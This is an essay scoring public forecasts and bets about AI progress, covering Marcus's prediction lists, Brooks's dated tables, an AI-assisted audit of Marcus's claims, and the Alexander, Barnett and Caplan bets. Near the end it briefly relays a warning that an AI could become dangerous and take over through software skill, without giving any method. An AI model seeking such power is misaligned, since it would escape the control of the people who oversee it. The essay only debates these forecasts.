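The repost also contains a prediction that may have been too optimistic. He wrote that GPT-5 would be "a lot better than GPT-4" and again guaranteed that minds would be blown. Four months later he called GPT-5 "underwhelming". That doesn't strictly contradict the first claim, since a model can be much better than its predecessor and still fall short of high hopes, but it suggests that the guarantee was wrong.

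### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 into seventeen of high confidence, six of medium and two of low. This improves on the GPT-4 list because it gives readers some idea of how surprised he would be if a prediction failed. One of the seventeen only reaffirms three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced its reasoning-trained model o3. The table groups the other sixteen. Its right-hand column is a judgement based on what people were saying around the start of 2025.

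| Subject | High-confidence prediction | Did informed people disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | No artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Yes, including Elon Musk |
| Model ability | No system solves more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Probably some |
| Model ability | Agents stay far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Yes, including the companies selling them |
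| Model ability | Models stay unreliable, hallucinate and make reasoning mistakes (three predictions) | Hardly anyone |
| Robots and cars | No humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie | Some heads of robot companies |
| Robots and cars | Driverless cars run in a modest number of cities | Yes, Musk again |
| Business | AI models earn little or no profit; OpenAI previews products long before wide release (two) | Hardly anyone |
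| Jobs | AI replaces few radiologists, and less than 10% of the workforce (two) | Hardly anyone, for a single year |
| Law | Little US regulation; safety institutes lack legal force; copyright lawsuits continue (three) | Hardly anyone |
| Energy | Power use rises and few companies disclose theirs | Hardly anyone |

Only six of the sixteen predictions concern what models can do, and one bad answer from a chatbot would be enough to confirm three of those six. The predictions about law and energy were mostly that existing conditions would continue for another year. Copyright lawsuits, for example, were already before the courts, and such cases usually take years. Marcus noted that OpenAI did not expect a profit until at least 2029, so the company agreed with his prediction about its profits.

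Five predictions had serious opponents. Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus was right to reject this. He was also right about humanoid robots, although matching Rosie is a very high standard. The forecast about agents is harder to score because it made an exception for "very narrow use cases". Brooks called coding a "high impact, but narrow use field". If he is right, the exception covers the one field where agents clearly worked, but a profession with millions of programmers might not count as narrow.

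Marcus did not say which of the seventeen he got wrong. One candidate is his statement that driverless cars would operate "mainly in the West", because Baidu was already running driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. The statement holds up better if he meant the western United States. Another is his prediction that much of the world would look increasingly to Europe for guidance on regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its own AI law.

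It matters which prediction was wrong. If "high confidence" meant 95% for all seventeen, his average Brier score would be about 0.055 (lower is better). An observer who gave 70% to the five disputed predictions and 99% to the other twelve would narrowly beat him with 0.050 if the miss was among the disputed five, but would score 0.084 if it was among the other twelve. These probabilities are invented, but they show why sixteen out of seventeen is not enough to judge the forecaster.

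He also did not say how many of his eight medium- and low-confidence predictions came true, which readers would need to know to check whether his confidence levels mean anything. One medium-confidence prediction was that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. Another was that some European systems would catch up with American and Chinese ones, which did not clearly happen.

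One of his low-confidence predictions, which was riskier than most of his high-confidence ones, did much better. He wrote that a large-scale cyberattack might well happen in 2025, with generative AI playing an important causal role. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic described this as a large-scale cyberattack.

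### How Marcus reviewed his earlier forecasts

In the same New Year post, Marcus reviewed his earlier predictions. His clearest admission was that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", since he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one at a valuation of over $150 billion. He gave himself partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment, a prediction he now called overstated. He also conceded that OpenAI had not yet become the WeWork of AI, a reference to the office-rental company whose value collapsed, though he thought it still might.

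Some of Marcus's correct predictions deserve credit. In March 2024 he listed seven expectations for the year, and by his account nearly all of them came true, with a caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. Companies released many models of roughly GPT-4's level and cut prices against each other, and no firm gained a lasting technical advantage. OpenAI did not release GPT-5, although Marcus noted that its fans kept predicting it all year. Other people disputed those forecasts, so they are better evidence of insight than most of his list for 2025. In December 2022 he also predicted that people would begin to die in cases linked to chatbots, and he counted a death in 2023 as confirmation.

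Other successes that Marcus claimed show his influence more than his accuracy. He counted it as a success that CNN, The Verge and the Wall Street Journal had taken up the idea of AI "hitting a wall". He also said that comments from industry insiders in late 2024 appeared to confirm his claim that pure scaling would run out. Insiders' opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained at different sizes.

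### The 2026 list so far

Marcus opened his list for 2026 by predicting that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and said he doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. That doubt now looks mistaken, since in September 2026 he was disputing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión (2026) reported in *AGI has arrived*. The prediction may still turn out right, but he gave no definition of AGI that could settle an argument about a particular system.

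His forecast that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product" has held up so far. In the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that there had still been no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home. The homes in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Brooks isn't a neutral source, since he runs a robot company and has argued against humanoids for years.

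Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". So far the evidence is against this. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at that valuation in September, up from $852 billion in March. Marcus had allowed that valuations "may go up before they fall", but if they fall after September 2026, the peak will have come in 2026.

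He expected a growing backlash against generative AI and said it would become an issue in November's midterm elections. He added that President Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI. At the end of September Trump was promising the opposite (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*), but the forecast can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline. His forecast that work on world models and hybrid AI would "escalate" has no measure, so almost any increase in papers or funding would satisfy it.

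Marcus ended the list by predicting that he would be less accurate in 2026 than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas. This forecast will be right if the others fail, so he gets some credit either way.

### A forecaster who refused to give numbers

In *gpt-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) thought that detailed forecasts about GPT-4 were worthless. Earlier research had found that larger models seldom do worse, but few other reliable trends. On some tasks models improve smoothly with size, and on others they score nothing until they suddenly succeed. Results also change with small differences in phrasing. Models don't learn easy things first, either. GPT-3 could translate well at a smaller size than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic.

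One prediction that nostalgebraist considered not worth making was "GPT-4 won't understand Morse code." It looked safe because no GPT model could handle Morse code yet, but nostalgebraist expected some larger model to learn it and had no reason to think GPT-4 would be too small. The result would therefore show nothing about GPT-4 or the forecaster, and people who guessed right would only gain an undeserved reputation for insight.

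That argument is persuasive about single guesses but weaker about many, because luck averages out over a long record. This is why people who score forecasts want many from the same person, with probabilities attached. If capabilities are unpredictable, a careful forecaster can also say so by giving a probability of 50%.

Instead of numbers, nostalgebraist made one prediction about the market, that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". For at least a year after release, businesses would use it for the same kinds of work as GPT-3 (marketing copy, text for search engines and some help with code), in roughly the same amounts. The reason was that nobody yet knew how to use these models, and nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to a company that sells nuclear fission by handing customers a panel with thousands of unlabelled knobs. Training the model on human ratings would not help, nostalgebraist argued, because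 it taught the model to play a helpful assistant without giving it a fixed set of functions that a user could learn.

The post's author was "fine" with having no precise test, but a note at the end gives one. It says OpenAI expected dramatic growth in revenue, so either the company's projection or the post's prediction would come true, "but not both". Reuters (2022) had reported the projection in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026), so the prediction failed its author's own test by a wide margin.

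The prediction was wrong about the amount of use but closer to right about how far it would transform industries. nostalgebraist had described the alternative as a world where GPT-4 wrote good novels or did everything expected of a junior programmer, and several industries were changing as a result. That had not happened by March 2024 either. Much of the growth came from people paying for ChatGPT, whose conversational design nostalgebraist had expected to confuse business users.

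### The least impressive thing GPT-4 would fail at

In August 2022 someone asked the users of LessWrong, a forum whose members write a lot about AI and forecasting, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. This is a good question because predicting that a model will fail at an easy task is riskier than predicting that it won't cure cancer, and people learn something if their guess is wrong.

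Many of the replies gave probabilities. One user was about 90% confident that GPT-4 would play a newly invented board game, as complex as chess, worse than an average person who was also new to it. The prediction applied to whatever OpenAI released as GPT-3's successor within two years, unless that model was trained specifically on such games. It was close to resolvable, and mainly lacked a named game and a judge. Marcus's seven predictions gave no probabilities and didn't compare the model with people.

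Someone else was roughly 85% confident that GPT-4 would not recognize pictures of letters and numbers made out of typed characters. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) later found in *ArtPrompt* that it identified single characters drawn this way only about a quarter of the time, so the forecast earns a Brier score of about 0.02. Another user was 95% confident that GPT-4 would be unable to contribute to the "core cognitive tasks" of AI programming. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the reward code for training simulated robots, and its code beat human experts' code on 83% of the tasks. If that counts as a core task, the forecast scores about 0.90. The two scores would then average 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Two forecasts by different people are too few to judge the forum, but they show how much one confident mistake can worsen an average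 score.

Whether some predictions were right depends on whether they are tested on a bare model or on a system built around it. One user was 90% sure that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer to "What is today's date?" The bare model cannot know the date, but ChatGPT usually gets it right because OpenAI's software puts the date into hidden text before the user's question. Another user avoided this problem by limiting the claim to GPT-4 without "some sort of external memory". That model, the user wrote, would be unable to play Twenty Questions honestly because it could not store a chosen object between questions.

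Sometimes a better prompt fixed a model's failure before the next model came out. One test asked how chess would change if pawns could move up to six squares on their first move. GPT-3 at first said little more than that pawns would become more powerful. It did much better after a user rewrote the prompt to explain why that answer was too simple. A skeptic who had published the first result as a limit on GPT-3 would have been wrong, because the failure depended on the prompt.

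The thread from August 2022 never became a track record, since no one collected the forecasts and resolved them all under the same rules.

### Rodney Brooks's dated table

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled each prediction NET (no earlier than the given year), BY (by the given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", or not before 2050). In his yearly reviews, he uses colours to mark each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

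Brooks's predictions are much easier to check than those in an annual essay, because readers can see the original wording, date and verdict side by side. Brooks wrote that he had not changed the predictions since he published them. People disagreed with some of them. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and remembers people taking great offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well overall but were slightly too optimistic.

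Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will not happen yet. NET dates outnumber BY dates by more than three to one, and new technologies usually arrive late, mostly because outside events delay them, as Brooks himself observed. In the summer of 2026 he settled seven more dates early, leaving nineteen predictions open. Six of the seven were NET dates, and he counted all six as correct. He got the only BY date wrong, which was for suborbital space-tourism flights more than once a week by 2026. The correct NET dates still carry some information, because Brooks chose the years and rivals in 2018 were naming earlier ones. But the pattern also fits a forecaster who expects every technology to be late, whether or not he understands the particular one.

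The tables contain few predictions about language models, and the best-known one that Brooks counts as correct is doubtful. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now says language models fulfilled this prediction, though he admits that he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. But language models are themselves deep learning, and Brooks describes them in the same review as built on the same kind of networks with many more layers. A strict judge would leave the prediction open until 2027.

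The hardest predictions to grade are about driverless taxis. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo, Google's sister company, has offered one in San Francisco for years. He argues that its cars are not really driverless, because remote staff guide them through unclear situations and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars needed remote help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. Seven years into the project, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where an achievement looks like what people promised but differs underneath. He still claims accuracy for the predictions it covers.

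bhelkey, replying to calvinfo, in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that in 2024 Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles in California between interventions that it had to report to the state. Brooks has a point about how the meaning of "driverless" has drifted. Yet he applied a looser rule to another prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty of the hundred biggest US cities before 2028. There he let services with remote helpers count, so that his prediction would be easier to refute, and it still held. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

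In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the following decade, including one on language models. He wrote that models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to good products, and that developers will surround models with a lot of machinery to keep them "boxed in". He chose not to date individual events this time, and the new predictions are more like Marcus's GPT-4 list than Brooks's own earlier tables. People may well disagree in 2036 about what "key" meant.

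### An audit of 2,218 claims

Marcus's lists cover a small part of his writing. In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt tried to score all of it in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026). He used AI models to look for every testable claim in the 474 posts that Marcus had put on his newsletter since May 2022, and they found 2,218. The resulting file gives each claim's date, text, type and subject, a verdict such as "supported", and a time horizon if it has one. The verdicts reflect the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

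Anthropic's Claude judged all 2,218 claims on its own, without recording which sources it used. As a more conservative check, ChatGPT separately grouped the material into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies. A further step reconciled the two sets of results. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, Goldblatt said the two sets of results agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security weaknesses and a financial bubble, and disagreed on borderline ones.

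Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong on checkable claims, and that he was best when he was specific and technical. The results varied a lot by subject. The models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. Goldblatt found the strongest evidence against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and said that Marcus made such claims more often as the contradictions accumulated.

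No human verified the verdicts. One reader asked why Claude had marked as supported a claim that Tesla's product names might cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that real evidence existed, such as crash investigations, but the file did not include it: "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" He agreed that the project was closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict. He also acknowledged the circularity of using language models to judge a critic of language models. A bias in either direction would affect thousands of verdicts at once. Having a second model check the first helps less than it seems to, because the two may have learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes.

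Another reader looked through the supported claims and found many that were vague, obvious or just opinions. One was that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Such entries raise the share of correct claims without showing foresight. Others in the discussion suspected that Marcus's accuracy came from repeating what everyone in the field already accepts. A third objection was that the audit scored every claim separately. If a writer used ten true statements about chatbot errors to support one false forecast of collapse, the audit would record ten successes and one failure.

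Many of the claims are not forecasts. The reader who asked about Tesla quoted two entries, both with an empty time horizon, and one of them describes the state of self-driving cars in February 2023. Checking such claims can show whether Marcus described the present accurately, but not whether he predicted the future.

A modest amount of human work would make the audit much more useful. If people checked a random sample of 200 claims against sources, they could estimate the overall share of correct claims to within about seven percentage points. They could also record whether each claim was a forecast and whether informed people disputed it at the time, without seeing how Claude had classified it.

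## Bets on AI ability that have been settled

A bet avoids some of the weaknesses of predictions graded by the person who made them. The two sides have to agree on a test, a deadline and often a judge, and the loser has to pay. The stakes also show roughly how confident each side is. Someone who risks $100 to win $100 breaks even by winning half the time, so she should accept only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 50%. If she risks $300 to win $100, she needs a chance above 75%. The break-even chance is called the bet's implied probability.

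Few people have bet publicly on what AI will be able to do, and fewer have settled their bets. Two of the settled bets began in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In both, the side that expected slower progress lost.

### Alexander and Vitor's five pictures

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns written descriptions into pictures. It drew the right objects but often combined them wrongly. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, one picture showed a half-human, half-raven creature. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies.

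According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such errors, since GPT-3 had solved most of the problems that Marcus published to criticize GPT-2. A reader called Vitor disagreed, thinking that drawing these scenes correctly required an internal model of the world and that the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. Vitor offered to bet and asked how to make the claim testable.

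Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two bettors would give five descriptions to the best image generator then available, chosen by Alexander, and collect ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, one of the ten pictures got the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. One scene was the woman in the library, with the raven and its key. The others were a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each description also named a style, such as oil painting or pixel art.

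The terms had nearly everything a resolvable prediction needs, but they favored Alexander. A model that drew the right scene only one time in ten would produce at least one correct picture in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That would give it about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five descriptions. Vitor had doubted that anyone would "truly" solve the problem soon, but the bet tested only whether a model could sometimes draw such scenes.

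### The early claim of victory

Alexander declared victory in September 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the five scenes correctly. Another Google model, Parti, got two, and drew a third correctly in its eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Alexander took the result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough to improve compositionality.

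Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that this changed the test. Pictures of men in top hats are common and pictures of robots in top hats are rare, so a program that ignored the grammar would be more likely to put the hat on the cat if the description had a robot instead of a man. They also complained that none of the robots looked like a farmer. Others thought the description with the cat was ambiguous, since the man could be the one wearing the hat.

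Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, then asked ten of its raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe. Nobody saw lipstick on the fox or thought that any robot looked like a farmer. The company also asked people who had not seen the descriptions to guess them from the pictures, and nobody mentioned the lipstick, the factory or the cathedral. This check was useful because people who know what a picture should show tend to see it there. The article's writer admitted missing that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand.

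Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the bet should continue. Alexander withdrew his claim, writing "Sorry to Vitor and others," according to *Edwin Chen*, a wiki page about Surge AI's founder. The stake was $3,000 according to Surge AI's article, but $100 according to Alexander's own posts.

| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
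| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, then Gwern |

In the repeat test in January 2024, DALL-E 3 succeeded only on the cat and farmer prompts, Surge AI reported, which surprised the forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% community forecast that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen by the end of 2023. Bettors on prediction markets had given 62%. These forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned. By Surge AI's count, Alexander's original guess of "a few months" was also wrong, although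 the bet gave him three years.

Judges still disagreed at the end of 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, credited Google's newer model with four of the five descriptions after only four pictures of each. Alexander looked at results from the same model and counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox.

The result was much clearer with GPT-4o, which drew all five scenes correctly on June 1, 2025, each at the first attempt. This was much stronger than the terms required, since a model that was right only half the time would do it about 3% of the time. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball looked somewhat orange, but Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Gwern was known as a supporter of scaling, so a skeptic might have preferred another judge, but Alexander would still have had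 four scenes under a stricter ruling on the ball. In his post, Alexander asks Vitor for the $100 and doesn't quote a reply.

### What GPT-4o's pictures proved

Alexander's post opens by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master" compositionality. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered anything. He called the argument a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a bolder one. He also wrote that the five descriptions had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. For that reason, he had thought the bet was stupid in 2022 and stayed out of it.

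Marcus supported this with a new test. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle still had a wheel.

However, memorized descriptions cannot explain all of GPT-4o's success. Marcus himself reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A reader of Astral Codex Ten changed the details in two of Marcus's challenges from 2022, and GPT-4o drew both correctly, including a horse riding a cowboy. These were new problems of the same kind as the published failures. GPT-4o was clearly better at keeping track of which object has which feature, a skill DALL-E 2 had lacked.

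Marcus's stage scene is difficult in a different way, because it includes familiar things with the wrong number of parts. The same reader suggested that some remaining errors came from drawing and not from understanding. Image generators tend to show clocks at ten past ten, probably because so many photographs do. When the reader asked the chatbot to write code for a diagram of a watch showing 3:20, it didn't default to ten past ten, but it still got the hands wrong. Claude, given the same request, got the watch more or less right. This was one informal test, so it doesn't settle whether the errors came from drawing or from understanding.

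The result is also weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because the terms allowed any method and the design changed. DALL-E 2 starts with random noise and cleans it up into a picture, whereas OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as building a picture in sequence, much as a language model writes text. A skeptic can therefore say that the change of design solved the problem. But Alexander's readers had predicted that solving it would take a new paradigm beyond language models, and the new design is closer to a language model than the old one.

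Alexander admitted that GPT-4o still failed on a harder scene he had devised, with a fox in lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but conceded that he could not prove the comparison. If he is right, models should gradually handle longer descriptions as they improve. Marcus expects easy counterexamples to remain at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander another bet.

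### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years at over 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, thought this was greatly overstated. They listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen by a set date. They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and odds of three to one in their favour for January 1, 2030.

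Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 deadline. Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid years before either deadline. The table gives Barnett's retrospective view of each milestone and an assessment of its status at the 2026 deadline.

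| Milestone | Barnett's later view | On January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Blind guessing scores 25%, so 80% is not high competence | Doubtful: average scores had passed 90%, but some subjects contain many faulty questions |
| A training run on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices, or using more than 10³⁰ operations | The existing trend would reach it | Unclear: developers rarely publish costs |
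| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met on OpenAI's figures for o1 |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS coding problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its checks | Unclear: few developers report it |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than people had thought | Met in July 2025 |
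| A robot that handles a load of dishes reliably and almost as fast as a person | Still thought the bet was right | No known demonstration with the required error rates |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Had not realized how well people drive | Not shown: Tesla's crash figures leave out mistakes that a driver corrected |

Meeting two milestones was enough for them to lose the bet. They could have contested the MATH milestone, because the terms excluded models that had seen any of the test problems in training. The Olympiad result is harder to dispute, because the bet used criteria from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who accepted the July 2025 result in a similar bet of his own.

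None of the seven had clearly happened when Barnett conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in each of the 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he would very probably lose, and that even a win would rest on a technicality. In a comment, evidently his, on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said his mistakes were having timelines that were too long and not noticing that he would lose the bet if existing trends continued.

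Barnett and Besiroglu were arguing about how fast AI would improve. Neither had claimed that language models could never lead to general intelligence, so their loss is evidence against forecasts of slow progress and only indirectly against skeptics. Someone who believes that language models will master every written exam and still lack general intelligence could have bet against Barnett and Besiroglu.

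### Caplan's exams

Barnett was on the winning side of a different bet, against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics, and it earned a D. He then bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March. Because the model might have learned from the published exam, Caplan also tried a new one, and GPT-4 got an A again.

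Two A grades do not meet the terms of this bet. But Caplan's January forecast badly misjudged the speed of progress, since he had allowed six years and the first A came within three months. Another advantage of essay exams over benchmarks is that teachers already use them to judge whether students understand a subject. However, Caplan wrote and graded these exams himself, and a grader who knows that an answer came from a machine may be harsher or kinder than usual.

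### What the odds reveal

A settled bet gives only a rough idea of how wrong the loser was. Vitor accepted even odds, which implies that Vitor thought Alexander had at least a 50% chance of losing. The loss gives Vitor a Brier score of 0.30 if Vitor was 55% sure of winning, and 0.98 if Vitor was 99% sure. Calling the problem "AI-complete" suggests that Vitor's confidence was near the top of that range, but the bet doesn't confirm it.

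In the 2030 bet, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so the bet was worth taking if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Soon after making it, Barnett said he personally put the chance of losing above 50%. If he had put the chance of two or more milestones by 2030 at 60%, his forecast would score 0.16 after the loss, which is better than a coin toss. Someone who counted only wins and losses would mark him wrong, even though he had thought the actual outcome was more likely than not.

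Some readers objected that the bet did not test the warning that had prompted it. The author of the warning had put the chance of danger at just over 30%, but Helm-Burger needed a chance of winning above 75% to break even on the 2030 bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of general intelligence, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should consider the milestones much more likely. He said he would be baffled if general intelligence were close while machines still could not wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems.

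The person who wrote the warning replied that an AI could become dangerous through extreme skill at software while understanding the physical world little better than the models of 2022. Driving and handling dishes would then be poor measures of how close the danger was. Since then, models have reached the mathematics milestones, while the dishwashing and Tesla milestones are unproven. That pattern fits the warning's account of uneven progress, though it doesn't confirm that such an AI could take over anything. It also fits Barnett's view that doing well on benchmarks is far from changing the economy.

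The shortage of takers is weak evidence too. One reader suggested that people's real beliefs might differ from their stated ones, since many LessWrong users claimed to expect general intelligence soon. But someone who set the money aside and won the 2030 bet would earn 33% over almost eight years, or under 4% a year, and another reader noted that an index fund would be expected to do better. People who expect AI to transform or destroy the world also have little use for winnings that arrive afterward. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, got around this problem in their own bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky will pay him back with winnings if humanity is still here in 2030.

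### How the losers changed their minds

Barnett began to revise his forecast within months. In the summer of 2022 Google's Minerva model solved about half of the MATH problems, and he lowered his estimated chances of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the break-even figures for his bets. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems as hard. When he downloaded the problems after Minerva's result, he found that many were simple exercises. He also found that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, because the researchers had not trained anything larger on the problems.

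Barnett concluded that MATH had been easier than he thought, and that Minerva's score was weaker evidence about language models than it seemed. One of his opponents argued instead that if existing models could already do this mathematics and nobody had noticed, they were more capable than people had believed, and Barnett should expect general intelligence much sooner. The opponent offered to replace MATH with another milestone and bet again. Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless in choosing the first set and did not want to do the research needed to find a good replacement.

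Barnett later gave separate dates for two meanings of general intelligence. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median (the date he thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after) had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. A critic argued that these changes were too small because the bet was supposed to test the claim that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029, so losing it should have moved Barnett close to those dates.

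Barnett's side of this argument is slightly stronger. He wrote in 2022, before he lost, that there was a large gap between benchmarks and economic change, so he did not invent the distinction to excuse the result. He thought regulation and war could delay change even after the software was ready. Still, he blamed five or six of his own seven tests after the fact, which makes a theory hard to refute, and a median forecast of 2047 gives critics little to check for many years. His defence of the dishwashing milestone was more useful, because a single good demonstration by the deadline could have proved him wrong.

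Caplan had written the exams himself, so he could less easily blame the test. After GPT-4 earned its first A, he wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf.

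## Bets still open, and offers nobody accepted

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress in AI. They listed ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet is meant to test generality, unlike most of the settled bets, which tested pictures, exams and benchmarks. Both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

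### The terms

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems, but allowed some tailoring to each task. The judges can count a task even if nobody has built a product for it, as long as it is technically feasible at modest cost, which the post puts at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Without this rule, Brundage could lose just because no company saw a market for AI-written obituaries.

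A panel of judges will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. The post says that Marcus and Brundage will choose the panel by mutual agreement, but it names no judges and doesn't explain what happens if the two cannot agree. Marcus mentioned no panel when he reviewed the bet at the end of 2025. The lack of a named panel is a serious gap, because the result depends on how the judges interpret words like "engaging", "cogent" and "Pulitzer-caliber".

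### What the odds imply

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus breaks even at about 9%. The post says the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. The warning is fair, since someone 95% sure of winning would also gladly take ten-to-one odds.

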